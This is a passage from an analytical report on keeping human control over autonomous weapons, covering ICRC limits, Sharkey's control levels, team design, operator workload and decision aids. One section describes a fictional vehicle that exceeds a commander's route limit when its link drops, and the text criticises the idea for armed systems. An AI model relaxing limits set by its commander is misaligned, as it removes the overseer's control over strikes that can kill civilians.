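| Duration | A timer | 20 minutes after arrival |
| Number of attacks | A counter, or a single warhead | One |
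| Aborting | A command link, and an automatic shutdown | Return to base if the link drops for 10 seconds |
| Knowledge before activation | Test results, including the objects that the software confuses with the target | Video of the valley less than 15 minutes old |

The target profile is a set of features that sensors can measure, such as heat, shape, weight, speed or radar emissions. The ICRC would allow only profiles of objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location or use. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the trip but not afterwards. Its shape and heat stay the same, so a profile based on them can't reflect the change. Sensors also can't reliably recognise a surrender, because a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to fire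 it.

Area and duration matter together, as Article 36 argued. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a tighter boundary and better fail-safes. Engineers can make some of these limits physical, so that they hold whatever the software settings. A gun bolted to a ship can't leave it, and a twenty-minute battery limits how long a drone can search.

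A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions set a precedent by exempting weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. A cap also needs a rule for counting attacks. The ICRC counts each selection and engagement of a specific object as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. This rule would stop a commander from calling a week of strikes one attack, which Article 36 feared could happen, but the ICRC acknowledges that governments disagree about what an "attack" is.

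A person can abort the attack, or the weapon can shut down automatically if it leaves its area, runs out of time or malfunctions. It might then stop, fly home or destroy itself. The ICRC accepts automatic shutdown as a fallback where supervision isn't feasible, but not as a substitute for taking precautions. This seems right, because a timer set for twenty minutes would not stop the attack if a civilian bus arrived after five.

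The last requirement is that the commander know, before activating the weapon, what its sensors measure, what is in the target profile, and how darkness, weather, jamming or decoys could change the result. The ICRC compares this with laser-guided bombs, which aren't autonomous but still require the officer using them to know that smoke can block the laser. With an autonomous weapon, the officer must also know what else in the area could trigger it. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon without knowing this is an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain, and it expects the ban to cover many weapons that use machine learning.

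### How much a smaller area helps

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of one of these settings. A weapon searches 100 square km for rocket launchers. The area has an average of 0.5 civilian trucks per square km, and the weapon mistakes 2 percent of trucks for launchers and attacks them.

expected wrongful attacks = area × trucks per square km × false-match rate = 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1

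If the number of trucks varies randomly around its average of 50, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent (64 percent if there are exactly 50 trucks). If the commander cuts the area to 10 square km, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls to about 10 percent.

This assumes that the weapon sees every truck exactly once, that its errors are independent of each other, and that it has enough munitions to attack everything it matches. Real conditions break these assumptions in different ways:

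- **Traffic.** If new trucks replace the old ones every hour, a six-hour search of the larger area meets 300 trucks instead of 50, and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises to six.
- **Shared causes.** Suppose the software makes no errors in clear weather but mistakes 20 percent of trucks in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. The average is still 2 percent. The chance of any wrongful attack on a given day falls to about 10 percent, but on a foggy day the weapon attacks about ten trucks.
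- **Uneven density.** Ten square km around a market road may contain as many trucks as the other ninety.

The smaller area also contains fewer launchers. If a force divides the 100 square km among ten weapons, each confined to 10 square km, the expected total is still one wrongful attack, and the chance of at least one is still 63 percent. The limit reduces the harm for each launcher destroyed only if someone uses it to choose better where to search. Scouts might know which part of the valley hides the launcher, or the commander might look at all ten areas and leave out the one with the market.

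Requirements can also cap the number of attacks. Suppose the larger area contains two real launchers, the software always recognises them, and a weapon with one warhead attacks the first match it finds. If it comes across launchers and trucks in random order, it will hit a truck about 26 percent of the time. This is much lower than the 63 percent risk without a cap, but the weapon can destroy at most one of the launchers.

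### Narrowing the mission or loosening the control

Suppose a force has promised that a supervisor can stop any attack, but enemy jamming cuts the link to its weapons beyond 20 km. The force can keep the weapons within 20 km, or it can drop the promise and let them operate beyond that range without a supervisor. Either change makes the rules match what happens in the field, but only the range limit keeps the supervisor in control.

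Narrowing the mission reduces the weapon's reach. Launchers beyond 20 km survive unless aircrews go after them and risk being shot down. The enemy may also learn the limits. If the weapon never strikes near a clinic, a launcher crew has a reason to park there, which puts the patients in danger. A commander may still accept these drawbacks, because the force can honestly say that someone was able to stop each attack.

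Loosening control gives a force more reach and speed, and lets a few people use many weapons. British officials are discussing such a change as they consider whether humans must always choose targets. But the force loses the last check, when someone might notice something nobody foresaw. It may also lose the ability to tell whether the looser rule is working, since a weapon without a communications link can't send back evidence of what it hit.

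Most real adjustments tighten some requirements and loosen others. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that if jamming makes supervision unreliable, a force should set tighter limits on target types and stricter requirements for fail-safes. If missiles arrive too fast for a person to judge each one, it should keep civilians away and limit what the defences may shoot at. An operator can safely give a weapon less attention while it flies to its search area than when it is armed and searching. But limits set before launch can't fully replace a person watching. A narrow target profile stops the weapon from attacking a bus by mistake, but doesn't stop it from attacking a launcher with a bus beside it.

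A military can also benefit from requiring more human control over a weapon. Britain's original Brimstone missile searched for its own targets within an area its user had set. This didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. The change made the missile usable there.

### Sharkey's levels, and when each is enough

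Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divided human supervisory control into five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, give them with small changes to the last two:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
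3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it or abort.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody intervenes afterwards.

Levels 1 to 3 put a human in the loop, level 4 puts one on the loop, and level 5 leaves people out of it. The scale is useful mainly because it separates kinds of approval that the phrase "in the loop" lumps together. For example, an operator has to compare targets at level 2 but only has to approve one at level 3. The scale doesn't measure how well people carry out the procedure at each level, however. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a system at level 2 or 3 is in effect an autonomous weapon if the person merely rubber-stamps the software's choice.

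Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar at the University of Cagliari, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the University of Naples, think that no single level of human control suits every weapon. Forbidding all autonomy in selecting and attacking targets would rule out missile defences that have raised few objections. If level 4 applied to every weapon, supervisors would be unable to keep up with increasingly fast weapons, and people are especially prone to automation bias when they can only override. Level 5 can work for targets that officers have located in advance, but it works badly for targets of opportunity. Even a planned search can go wrong, because a weapon like the Harpy NG can patrol for hours and might still be searching when civilians enter the area.

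The level should therefore depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a short earlier version of the proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini make level 1 or 2 the default. Governments could agree internationally on exceptions, each written as an if-then rule. For example, if a system only defends against rockets and shells, then level 4 is enough.

| Weapon and use | Level of control |
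| --- | --- |
| Anything without an agreed exception | 1 or 2 |
| Planned attack on a target that people chose earlier | 3, to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack on people, or on objects with people inside, in a structured setting without civilians | At least 3, to check for anyone surrendering or wounded |
| Purely defensive system, such as Iron Dome | 4 |
| Weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm | A strong reason for 1 or 2 |

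The default is the best part of the proposal because a government that wants less control has to justify it. Engineers also learn early what a weapon needs. If it needs level 2, for example, it must have a display that shows several targets and a link that can carry the operator's choice.

The exceptions are weaker. "Defensive" is a vague word, and a government could apply it to a drone that hunts rocket launchers deep in enemy territory because the drone stops rockets. The rules can also conflict. An interceptor drone that circles a city waiting for attackers is defensive, which points to level 4, but it also loiters, which points to level 1 or 2. Governments would have to settle such cases one by one, and they have struggled to agree on much less in Geneva. The levels also don't limit how large an area one person supervises, so a supervisor watching 10 square km and one watching 1,000 are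 both at level 4.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC starts from the settings instead of the levels. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes these limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Their users must limit how long and over how large an area they operate.
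- Their users must limit the scale of use, including the number of engagements.
- They may operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. Where this isn't feasible, they must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves.

Since 2021, the ICRC's proposal has become stricter on targets and looser on supervision. In 2021 the ICRC called for limits on target types "such as" a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but it now insists on that restriction. The 2021 text also called for effective supervision and timely intervention, to which the newer text adds the words "maximum extent feasible" and the self-destruct fallback. The ICRC now relies more on limits set before launch, perhaps because jamming has made links to weapons less dependable.

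Both proposals would prohibit the search for launchers among the trucks. Amoroso and Tamburrini would prohibit it because the weapon loiters and looks for targets of opportunity without a person choosing among them, and the ICRC would prohibit it because there are trucks in the search area. If the same weapon searched an empty desert, the ICRC's limits could permit it even without a supervisor, provided that supervision wasn't feasible and the weapon could destroy itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to choose each target unless governments had agreed on an exception.

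The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people is compatible with Amoroso and Tamburrini's position that a robot sentry in the Korean demilitarised zone would be acceptable at level 3. At that level a person approves each shot, so the sentry isn't an autonomous weapon and the ban wouldn't apply to it.

The rule about civilians is the ICRC's strictest limit and would be the hardest to meet on land. Commanders might object that it prohibits autonomous weapons in most places where armies fight. The ICRC responds that current practice is already close to the rule, because forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of them. This practice is good evidence that the rule suits ship defences, but weaker evidence that armies would accept it for the drones they are buying now.

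The ICRC gives no figures for area, duration or number of attacks, so commanders would still choose them. Outsiders would find those choices about as hard to challenge as the American standard of "appropriate levels" of judgment.

### How the limits fail

Civilians can enter the area after the commander has checked it. At sea or in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft away. On land it can put up barriers and signs, but a family fleeing shelling may not see them or may have no other road. The check becomes less reliable as more time passes between it and the last possible strike. A commander can estimate this delay during planning. If the video of the area is fifteen minutes old at launch, the flight takes thirty minutes and the search takes twenty, the last strike could rely on video that is more than an hour old.

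A target profile can also match civilian objects. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a profile of an enemy submarine, but a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could also match trucks driven by fleeing civilians. Engineers can require a closer match before the weapon attacks, but the weapon will then fail to recognize more real targets. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a stricter setting cuts the false-match rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent but makes the weapon overlook four launchers in ten. A brigade under rocket fire will want to return to the looser setting. Crews can detect a poor profile by checking the wreckage for objects that weren't on the target list, but only if someone can get to the site.

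Commanders under pressure can loosen several limits at once, and the effects multiply. The smaller search had 0.1 expected wrongful attacks. If the commander doubles the area to 20 square km, doubles the duration so that the weapon meets twice as many trucks, and accepts a false-match rate of 4 percent instead of 2, the expected number rises to 0.8. The chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from about 10 percent to 55 percent. Each change might look modest to the officer who approves it, so an officer reviewing a request to change one setting should recalculate the total risk. The ICRC already sees militaries moving towards more types of targets and more situations of use.

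Landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are the longest-running test of this approach. Governments restricted them in 1980, and in 1996 added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. A year later most governments decided that such limits weren't enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal under restrictions. This history is stronger evidence for the ICRC's call to ban weapons that target people than for a general claim that limits never hold. Limits on newer weapons may be easier to enforce, because software can record every change to a setting and who made it. If the records show no refused requests for a larger area or more time, the limits have probably stopped working.

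## Human-machine teaming: dividing the work between people and machines

Limits on targets, area and time reduce the number of bad decisions a weapon can make, but they don't determine whether a person or a machine makes each decision during the attack. Designers of human-machine teams try to assign those decisions in advance. They hope that if machines do most of the flying and searching, people will have time to judge the targets.

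### Designing a team

Suppose a fighter pilot directs three armed drones that are searching for rocket launchers. The designers list every task in the mission and assign each one to the pilot or to the drones' software. They then set the conditions under which a task passes from one to the other, and decide what information the pilot and the software must exchange. The pilot needs to know what the drones are doing, and the software needs input on what the pilot has decided and whether the pilot is free to respond.

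| Task | Who does it | When it changes hands | What each side shows the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying the drones | Software | The pilot can order a new route at any time | Position, fuel and planned route |
| Searching for launchers | Software | A possible match goes to the pilot | The image, its age, and the parts of the area that the drone can't see |
| Selecting the target | Pilot | It can pass to a second crew member, never to software | Requests waiting for an answer, and the time left for each |
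| Releasing the weapon | Software, after the pilot authorises it | The authorisation lapses after 30 seconds, or if a new vehicle comes near | A countdown, and confirmation that the drone received the order |
| Aborting | Pilot or software | Either can abort without the other's agreement | The reason for the abort |

The conditions for transferring control need the most care. When one pilot passes the controls to another, both say so aloud, so that neither wrongly assumes the other is flying. A drone's request to the pilot needs a similar confirmation, and the drone needs something safe to do until the pilot responds. In this example, it keeps circling and doesn't attack, unlike the drone in Trabucco's invented case.

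Designers can also let software take on more of the work when the person is overloaded. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe an earlier laboratory system that estimated people's workload as they supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and adjusted the level of automation to match. The people's overall performance improved. Software could safely take on more of the flying this way. But if it also took on target selection, the pilot would lose that decision when busiest, which is probably when the drones are finding the most targets.

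Military planners often divide tasks by asking what people and machines each do better. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern Denmark, traces this habit to lists that engineers have used since at least the 1970s, and finds it in a 2018 concept note from the British defence ministry. Bode sides with engineers who criticise the lists for treating strengths and weaknesses as fixed. Giving a task to a machine changes the work left for the person. A pilot who used to search the valley for launchers and now only answers alerts has to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, which people do badly, and knows less about the valley when an alert comes. Designers therefore have to ask whether the remaining tasks make up a job that someone can do well.

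### Five patterns of control

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways to arrange control and what each demands of the person's mind. They keep the term "human-machine teaming" for the fifth, which is a narrower use than most.

| Pattern | What the person decides | What the person needs | Example |
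| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Real-time control | Each action, or whether to step in | An accurate picture of what is happening now | One operator with a small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | The same, shared among several people | A picture that is complete for the group, though each member may have only part of it | The crew of a Reaper drone |
| 3. Prior control | Detailed instructions before the mission | The ability to foresee every situation that matters morally | The Harpy, which attacks radars |
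| 4. Goal-based control | A goal, while the machine chooses its actions | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | A fictional small drone that hunts for a person's face |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | Shared work, with coordination when needed | Justified trust in the team, and readiness to step in | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The first pattern includes both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because both act on live information. The third and fourth patterns move the decision to before launch, as the limits on targets and area do. Control then depends on whether the person's expectations turn out to be right. In one example, someone sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. Van Diggelen and his co-authors think the person may have lost control if the drone meets an unforeseen funeral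 procession.

This test makes control depend partly on luck, because two officers might prepare equally well and only one of them might meet a procession. It would be fairer to ask whether the officer could reasonably have foreseen what happened, which someone can also answer before launch.

The examples show that control depends heavily on the surroundings. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the Harpy controllable because its makers didn't design it for cities and it searches for at most two hours, so its user doesn't have to predict events further ahead. Amoroso and Tamburrini were less confident about the related Harpy NG. The fictional drone comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which swarms of small drones kill political opponents. It fails the test because its operator can't predict how it would treat bystanders or people who look like the target. The maker's assurances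 don't help, because the maker knows nothing about the place where the operator will use it.

Under the fifth pattern, robots in the imagined house search scout ahead and alert the soldiers to a hidden compartment and a man in a closet, and the soldiers decide what to do. Van Diggelen and his co-authors judged that control through this kind of teamwork was not yet feasible, because the most advanced AI systems available at the time showed only elementary team behaviour.

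They advise designers to choose a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, because these patterns are harder to build and test and make responsibility harder to assign. Fast action, a need for radio silence, poor links and large numbers of machines all favour a higher pattern, while unpredictable surroundings and high risk favour a lower one. A battle fought near a town under jamming has most of these features at once, so the advice supports both choices in the cases where it matters most. The fifth pattern might eventually resolve this conflict. Until it works, a force in such a battle has to narrow the mission or put more people close enough to control the weapons.

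### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. It builds on mission command, a doctrine with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army that NATO has adopted. The commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. The proposal treats a machine as a subordinate. A person decides on the goal, the limits and which events the machine must report, but no longer supervises each action. Supporters expect this to keep the speed that makes autonomy attractive and to work better under jamming, because it doesn't need a continuous link.

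The paper illustrates this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. Its software offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with partial cover. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. When it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only workable detour adds 7 percent, so the vehicle sends the commander a message, which doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the link returns.

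Hepworth and his co-authors count this as a success. It probably is one for a soldier who needs surgery, since waiting for an answer could be fatal. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it couldn't reach the person entitled to change it, and it would be dangerous for a weapon to do the same. Suppose a commander tells a drone to destroy rocket launchers but to attack nothing within 500 metres of a clinic. The drone finds a launcher 450 metres from the clinic and loses its link to the commander. If its software may relax limits to serve the commander's wider purpose, it attacks. The enemy could also deliberately cause such an attack by jamming the link.

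An armed version would therefore need two kinds of limit. The machine could exceed limits on things like travel time and fuel when it has good reason, but never those on target types, area or distance from civilians, whatever happens to the link. Hepworth and colleagues call for legal and ethical guardrails, but their story doesn't show which limits would be absolute.

The evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent is also weak. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker asked whether the principles of intent, orders and initiative could apply to machines, and answered "yes and no" for each. Hepworth and his co-authors changed all three answers to yes, with a qualification for initiative, based largely on the story they had written. They agreed with Bunker that mutual trust doesn't apply, because a machine can't trust its commander. A commander can at most have justified confidence in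 the machine.

### Humans as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, compares the person working with an autonomous weapon to the handler of a military dog. Handlers can't see into a dog's mind, but they can learn from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks people could get to know opaque software in a similar way. The handler's main decision is whether to release the system in a particular place and under particular conditions, which depends on whether it is likely to behave properly there. Hepworth's commander would instead ask what the machine should achieve.

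The proposal would change training more than it would change the weapon. Wood wants the future handlers present while engineers train the software, so that they see the data, the mistakes and the corrections. The handlers should also try to trick the system until it fails. Most armies would instead expect to receive a finished system and then teach people to operate it. In the field, an officer may order a handler to use the system for a task, but the handler must refuse if the danger to civilians is too great. After a mission, handlers should help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

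Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Fear or frenzy can cause a dog to make a mistake, while software fails because of problems such as bad data, programming errors or electronic warfare. Networked machines can also repeat one mistake across a whole fleet. Another problem is that handlers can become attached to their machines. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Another soldier, in tears, asked a repair shop to put a robot named "Scooby-Doo" back together. If handlers risk their lives for a machine, much of the purpose of having it is lost. As one remedy, Wood suggests teaming people with a program that can move between vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner.

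A more serious difficulty is that a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, whereas a dog changes slowly. After an update, a handler's sense of how the system behaves may be out of date without the handler knowing it. Having a say in how the system is retrained helps, but handlers would also have to repeat some of their own training after each significant update. Long experience of a reliable system can also encourage automation bias, because the handler sees fewer reasons to check it.

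Wood wants handlers to regard the system as a collaborator, although it isn't an agent. Hepworth and his co-authors describe how that attitude could mislead people. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers conclude that it has bonded with him, when its algorithm is giving too much weight to familiar data. Soldiers who believe in the bond will predict the vehicle's behaviour badly. Wood's insistence on deliberately breaking the system is a partial safeguard, because people who have watched it fail in silly ways are less likely to think of it as loyal. But he reports no trial comparing handlers with ordinary operators.

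### How many vehicles one person can run

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. A common estimate is:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10, one operator can handle at most seven drones. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for six others. Handling all seven takes the full 70-second cycle and leaves the operator no break, so a sensible commander would plan for fewer.

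Decisions about attacks take longer. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every 300 seconds, and the pilot needs 90 seconds to judge it. Three drones then take up 270 of every 300 seconds, or 90 percent of the pilot's time, and a fourth would raise that to 120 percent. The formula also gives a limit of three drones, since each drone needs no decision for 210 seconds between requests, and 210 ÷ 90 + 1 is about 3.3.

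Even three drones are too many if they also need the routine interactions from the first example. Each drone needs three of these interactions in the 210 seconds between attack decisions, which adds 30 seconds. Each drone then takes 120 seconds out of every 300, so three drones need 360 seconds and the pilot can manage only two. Even with two, a 90-second decision about one drone leaves the other unattended for longer than the 60 seconds it can fly alone. The pilot also has to fly an aircraft. The team in the table works only if the drones can fly unattended for several minutes, or if a second crew member makes some of the decisions.

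Averages hide another problem, which is that requests can arrive together. If all three drones find something at the same moment, the third answer comes after 270 seconds. For a person with several weapons, the decision-time test therefore needs another term:

decision time > time waiting for the person + time to perceive + time to judge + time to transmit

If the launchers drive away after four minutes, the pilot passes this test for each drone alone but fails it for the three together.

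A force that wants more drones per pilot will be tempted to shorten the time for each decision. At 30 seconds per decision, the formula allows ten drones per pilot, if the drones need nothing else from the pilot. The formula doesn't account for whether 30 seconds is long enough to notice a bus beside the launcher. If the average time per approval falls whenever a unit adds drones, the pilots are probably rushing their decisions to keep up with the workload.

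### What the experiments found

Some field trials seem to contradict these small numbers. OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested large swarms of ground and air vehicles at military training sites built to look like towns. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, designed its system for a single operator with up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team that wanted one operator to command more than 150.

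Adams and her co-authors, who were on the first team, studied the people directing its swarm during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. To have a building searched, the commander selected it and chose a ready-made tactic, and software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes. Adams told Oregon State University, where she works, that a swarm commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

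The team estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mostly from wearable sensors and a noise meter. An algorithm combined estimates of mental, speech, hearing and physical effort with a modeled figure for visual effort, which the team didn't measure. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The algorithm classed 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders crossed the overload threshold often but briefly, and completed their missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real-world missions.

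The trial had only two participants, who had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The overload threshold came from earlier laboratory work, including the study with the simulated aircraft. The "one person" also had a lot of help. Others swapped batteries during the mission and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the scenario had knocked out, and someone had written and rehearsed the mission plan beforehand.

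For the control of weapons, the trial's main limitation is that the swarm was looking for printed markers, which stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A vehicle identified each marker by looking up its code, and vehicles "neutralised" some of them over Bluetooth. Nobody had to decide whether a man with a rifle was surrendering, or whether an attack would kill too many people nearby. The trial is reasonable evidence that an expert can move 100 vehicles around a town, but it provides little evidence of how many attacks that expert could judge.

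The formula can fit these results if the commander controls groups instead of single vehicles. Seven groups of 15 make 105 vehicles, but the commander has only seven things to attend to. This works for searching buildings because one order can suit the whole group. The decision to attack depends on who is near each target, so a single approval for 15 vehicles would have to cover 15 different judgments. Such an approval would again raise Article 36's concern about counting many strikes as one attack.

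The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 people in total. They watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by up to 16.

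Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, but their direction affected how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people reported the same or lower workload than people whose swarm hadn't changed. After a small decrease, they reported the same or higher workload, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. With changes of eight or more drones, these workload differences faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

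Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles gradually and removing them in larger steps. In a team like the pilot's, if another operator dropped out, the pilot would receive the extra drones one at a time. The advice is tentative because the samples were small, the participants were members of the public, and the paper reports no significance tests. The task was also much simpler than judging an attack. The researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. They also warn against looking for a universal limit, because fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm.

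### Who is responsible in a team

When people in a team make a mistake, a court can ask what each of them did. Critics worry that calling a machine a teammate lets the people blame a member that nobody can punish. Van Diggelen and his colleagues partly share this concern, noting that responsibility gets harder to assign as more people and machines share control, and that indirect forms of control make it easier for the person in charge to evade responsibility.

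Bode thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of word, because the ability to choose and act is spread across people and machines and emerges from how they interact. In the search for launchers, engineers choose the training data, the software determines which images the pilot sees, and the pilot chooses among them, so none of them makes the whole decision. Bode expects the machines' influence to grow, because people facing too much data and too little time tend to accept what the software proposes. The last person in the process can then become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

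Hepworth and his co-authors reply that responsibility can't disappear, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine. They would hold people accountable through the military unit and its chain of command. This shows that someone is responsible for sending the machine out, but it's less helpful when a particular strike kills civilians, because blaming a whole unit can mean that nobody in it is held responsible.

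Wood answers more specifically that a dog's handler is responsible when it bites the wrong person, because deciding when to take off the muzzle is the handler's job, and that the same should hold for the handler of an AI system. Investigators would then know whom to hold responsible. But this is fair only if the handler had the long training and the power to refuse that Wood describes. A soldier who received the system last week and has orders to use it would still be a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, even if they were called a handler.

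Bode also wants to keep people responsible, because international law needs people it can assign duties to. Even when many causes contribute to a strike, one person can still have the duty to prevent it if it is unlawful. She recommends that militaries map, function by function, how much room the person really has to exercise judgement, and then decide where giving the machine a larger role is acceptable. She suggests that this may be less troubling in processing data than in nominating targets.

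For the pilot with three drones, that map could start from the task table, and a log could record who held each task at each moment. Suppose investigators of an unlawful strike find in the log that the pilot accepted the request four seconds before the drone fired, while two other requests were waiting. They should then look first at whoever decided that one pilot could run three drones.

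## Intelligence augmentation: helping the person decide

Intelligence augmentation is meant to help people make the decisions that a human-machine team leaves to them. A pilot with 90 seconds to judge a possible rocket launcher might get a sharper image, an estimate of how many people are nearby, and a warning that the video is old. These aids change what the pilot knows, unlike a brain-computer interface, which would change how quickly the pilot receives information or sends a command.

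A good aid could let one person make more decisions without making them worse. But as Davidovic argued, it may also make it too easy to agree with its advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice they have good reason to accept.

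### What the aids do

Software can help at every step between the sensor and the decision. In the search for a rocket launcher, it might work like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting sensor data | Searches hours of video and passes on the frames that contain vehicles | The analyst never sees a launcher in the frames it discarded |
| Proposing targets | Compares each vehicle with known launchers and gives it a score | A farm truck with pipes on its roof gets a high score |
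| Estimating civilian harm | Combines the size of the blast with an estimate of who is nearby | The estimate relies on old records of who lives there |
| Ranking options | Lists weapons and attack times in order of preference | The list leaves out waiting, or puts speed ahead of harm |
| Showing confidence and contrary evidence | Displays the score along with reasons to doubt it | The operator reads the score and skips the reasons |

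The civilian-harm estimate looks more reliable than it is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten people live in the houses within range of the blast, that half of them are usually home at noon, and that the blast would kill or injure 40 percent of those present. The software's estimate is two casualties. If eight people fleeing another town have moved in and stay indoors all day, the correct estimate is more than five. The error is in the data about who is home, so an operator can't detect it by checking the arithmetic.

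Confidence scores can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that software recognises 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 10 percent of trucks for launchers. In a test with 100 launchers and 100 trucks, it makes 100 matches, of which 90 are right, so its makers might reasonably display "90 percent" beside each match. In a valley with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, the same software makes 109 matches, of which only 9, or about 8 percent, are right. Engineers should therefore adjust the score for the place of use, or the display should at least warn the operator that they haven't.

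### Widening and narrowing

Some aids widen what a person considers by adding information, such as a second camera angle, last month's photograph of the same spot, or a note about a clinic behind the trees. Others narrow it by removing images, objects or options before the person looks. Most systems do both. Some narrowing is unavoidable when drones record more video than analysts can watch.

The difference matters because an operator can't question information that the screen doesn't show. One display might show a single vehicle, a score of 94 and a button to approve the attack. Another might show the same vehicle next to the farm truck that the software finds most similar, give the age of the image, and mark every object within 200 metres that the software couldn't identify. Both leave the decision to a person, but only the second shows anything that might lead the person to refuse.

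Galdorisi's "pros and cons" matrix would give the person more to consider if it included real contrary evidence, but less if the software chose which cons to list and left out the ones it couldn't measure. When a decision aid has to discard material, a force can have an analyst regularly examine a random sample of what was discarded. This won't recover a particular launcher or school that the software missed, but it can show what kinds of things the software tends to miss.

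### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A person reviews each one before an attack. If the reviewer never refuses a correct target:

wrongful attacks = wrong proposals × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, 100 of them in error. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 20 wrongful attacks through, and one who catches 30 percent lets 70 through, though both count as a human in the loop. An outsider would struggle to tell them apart by their approval rates, because the first approves 920 proposals and the second approves 970. Planting known errors among the proposals would show what share of them each reviewer catches.

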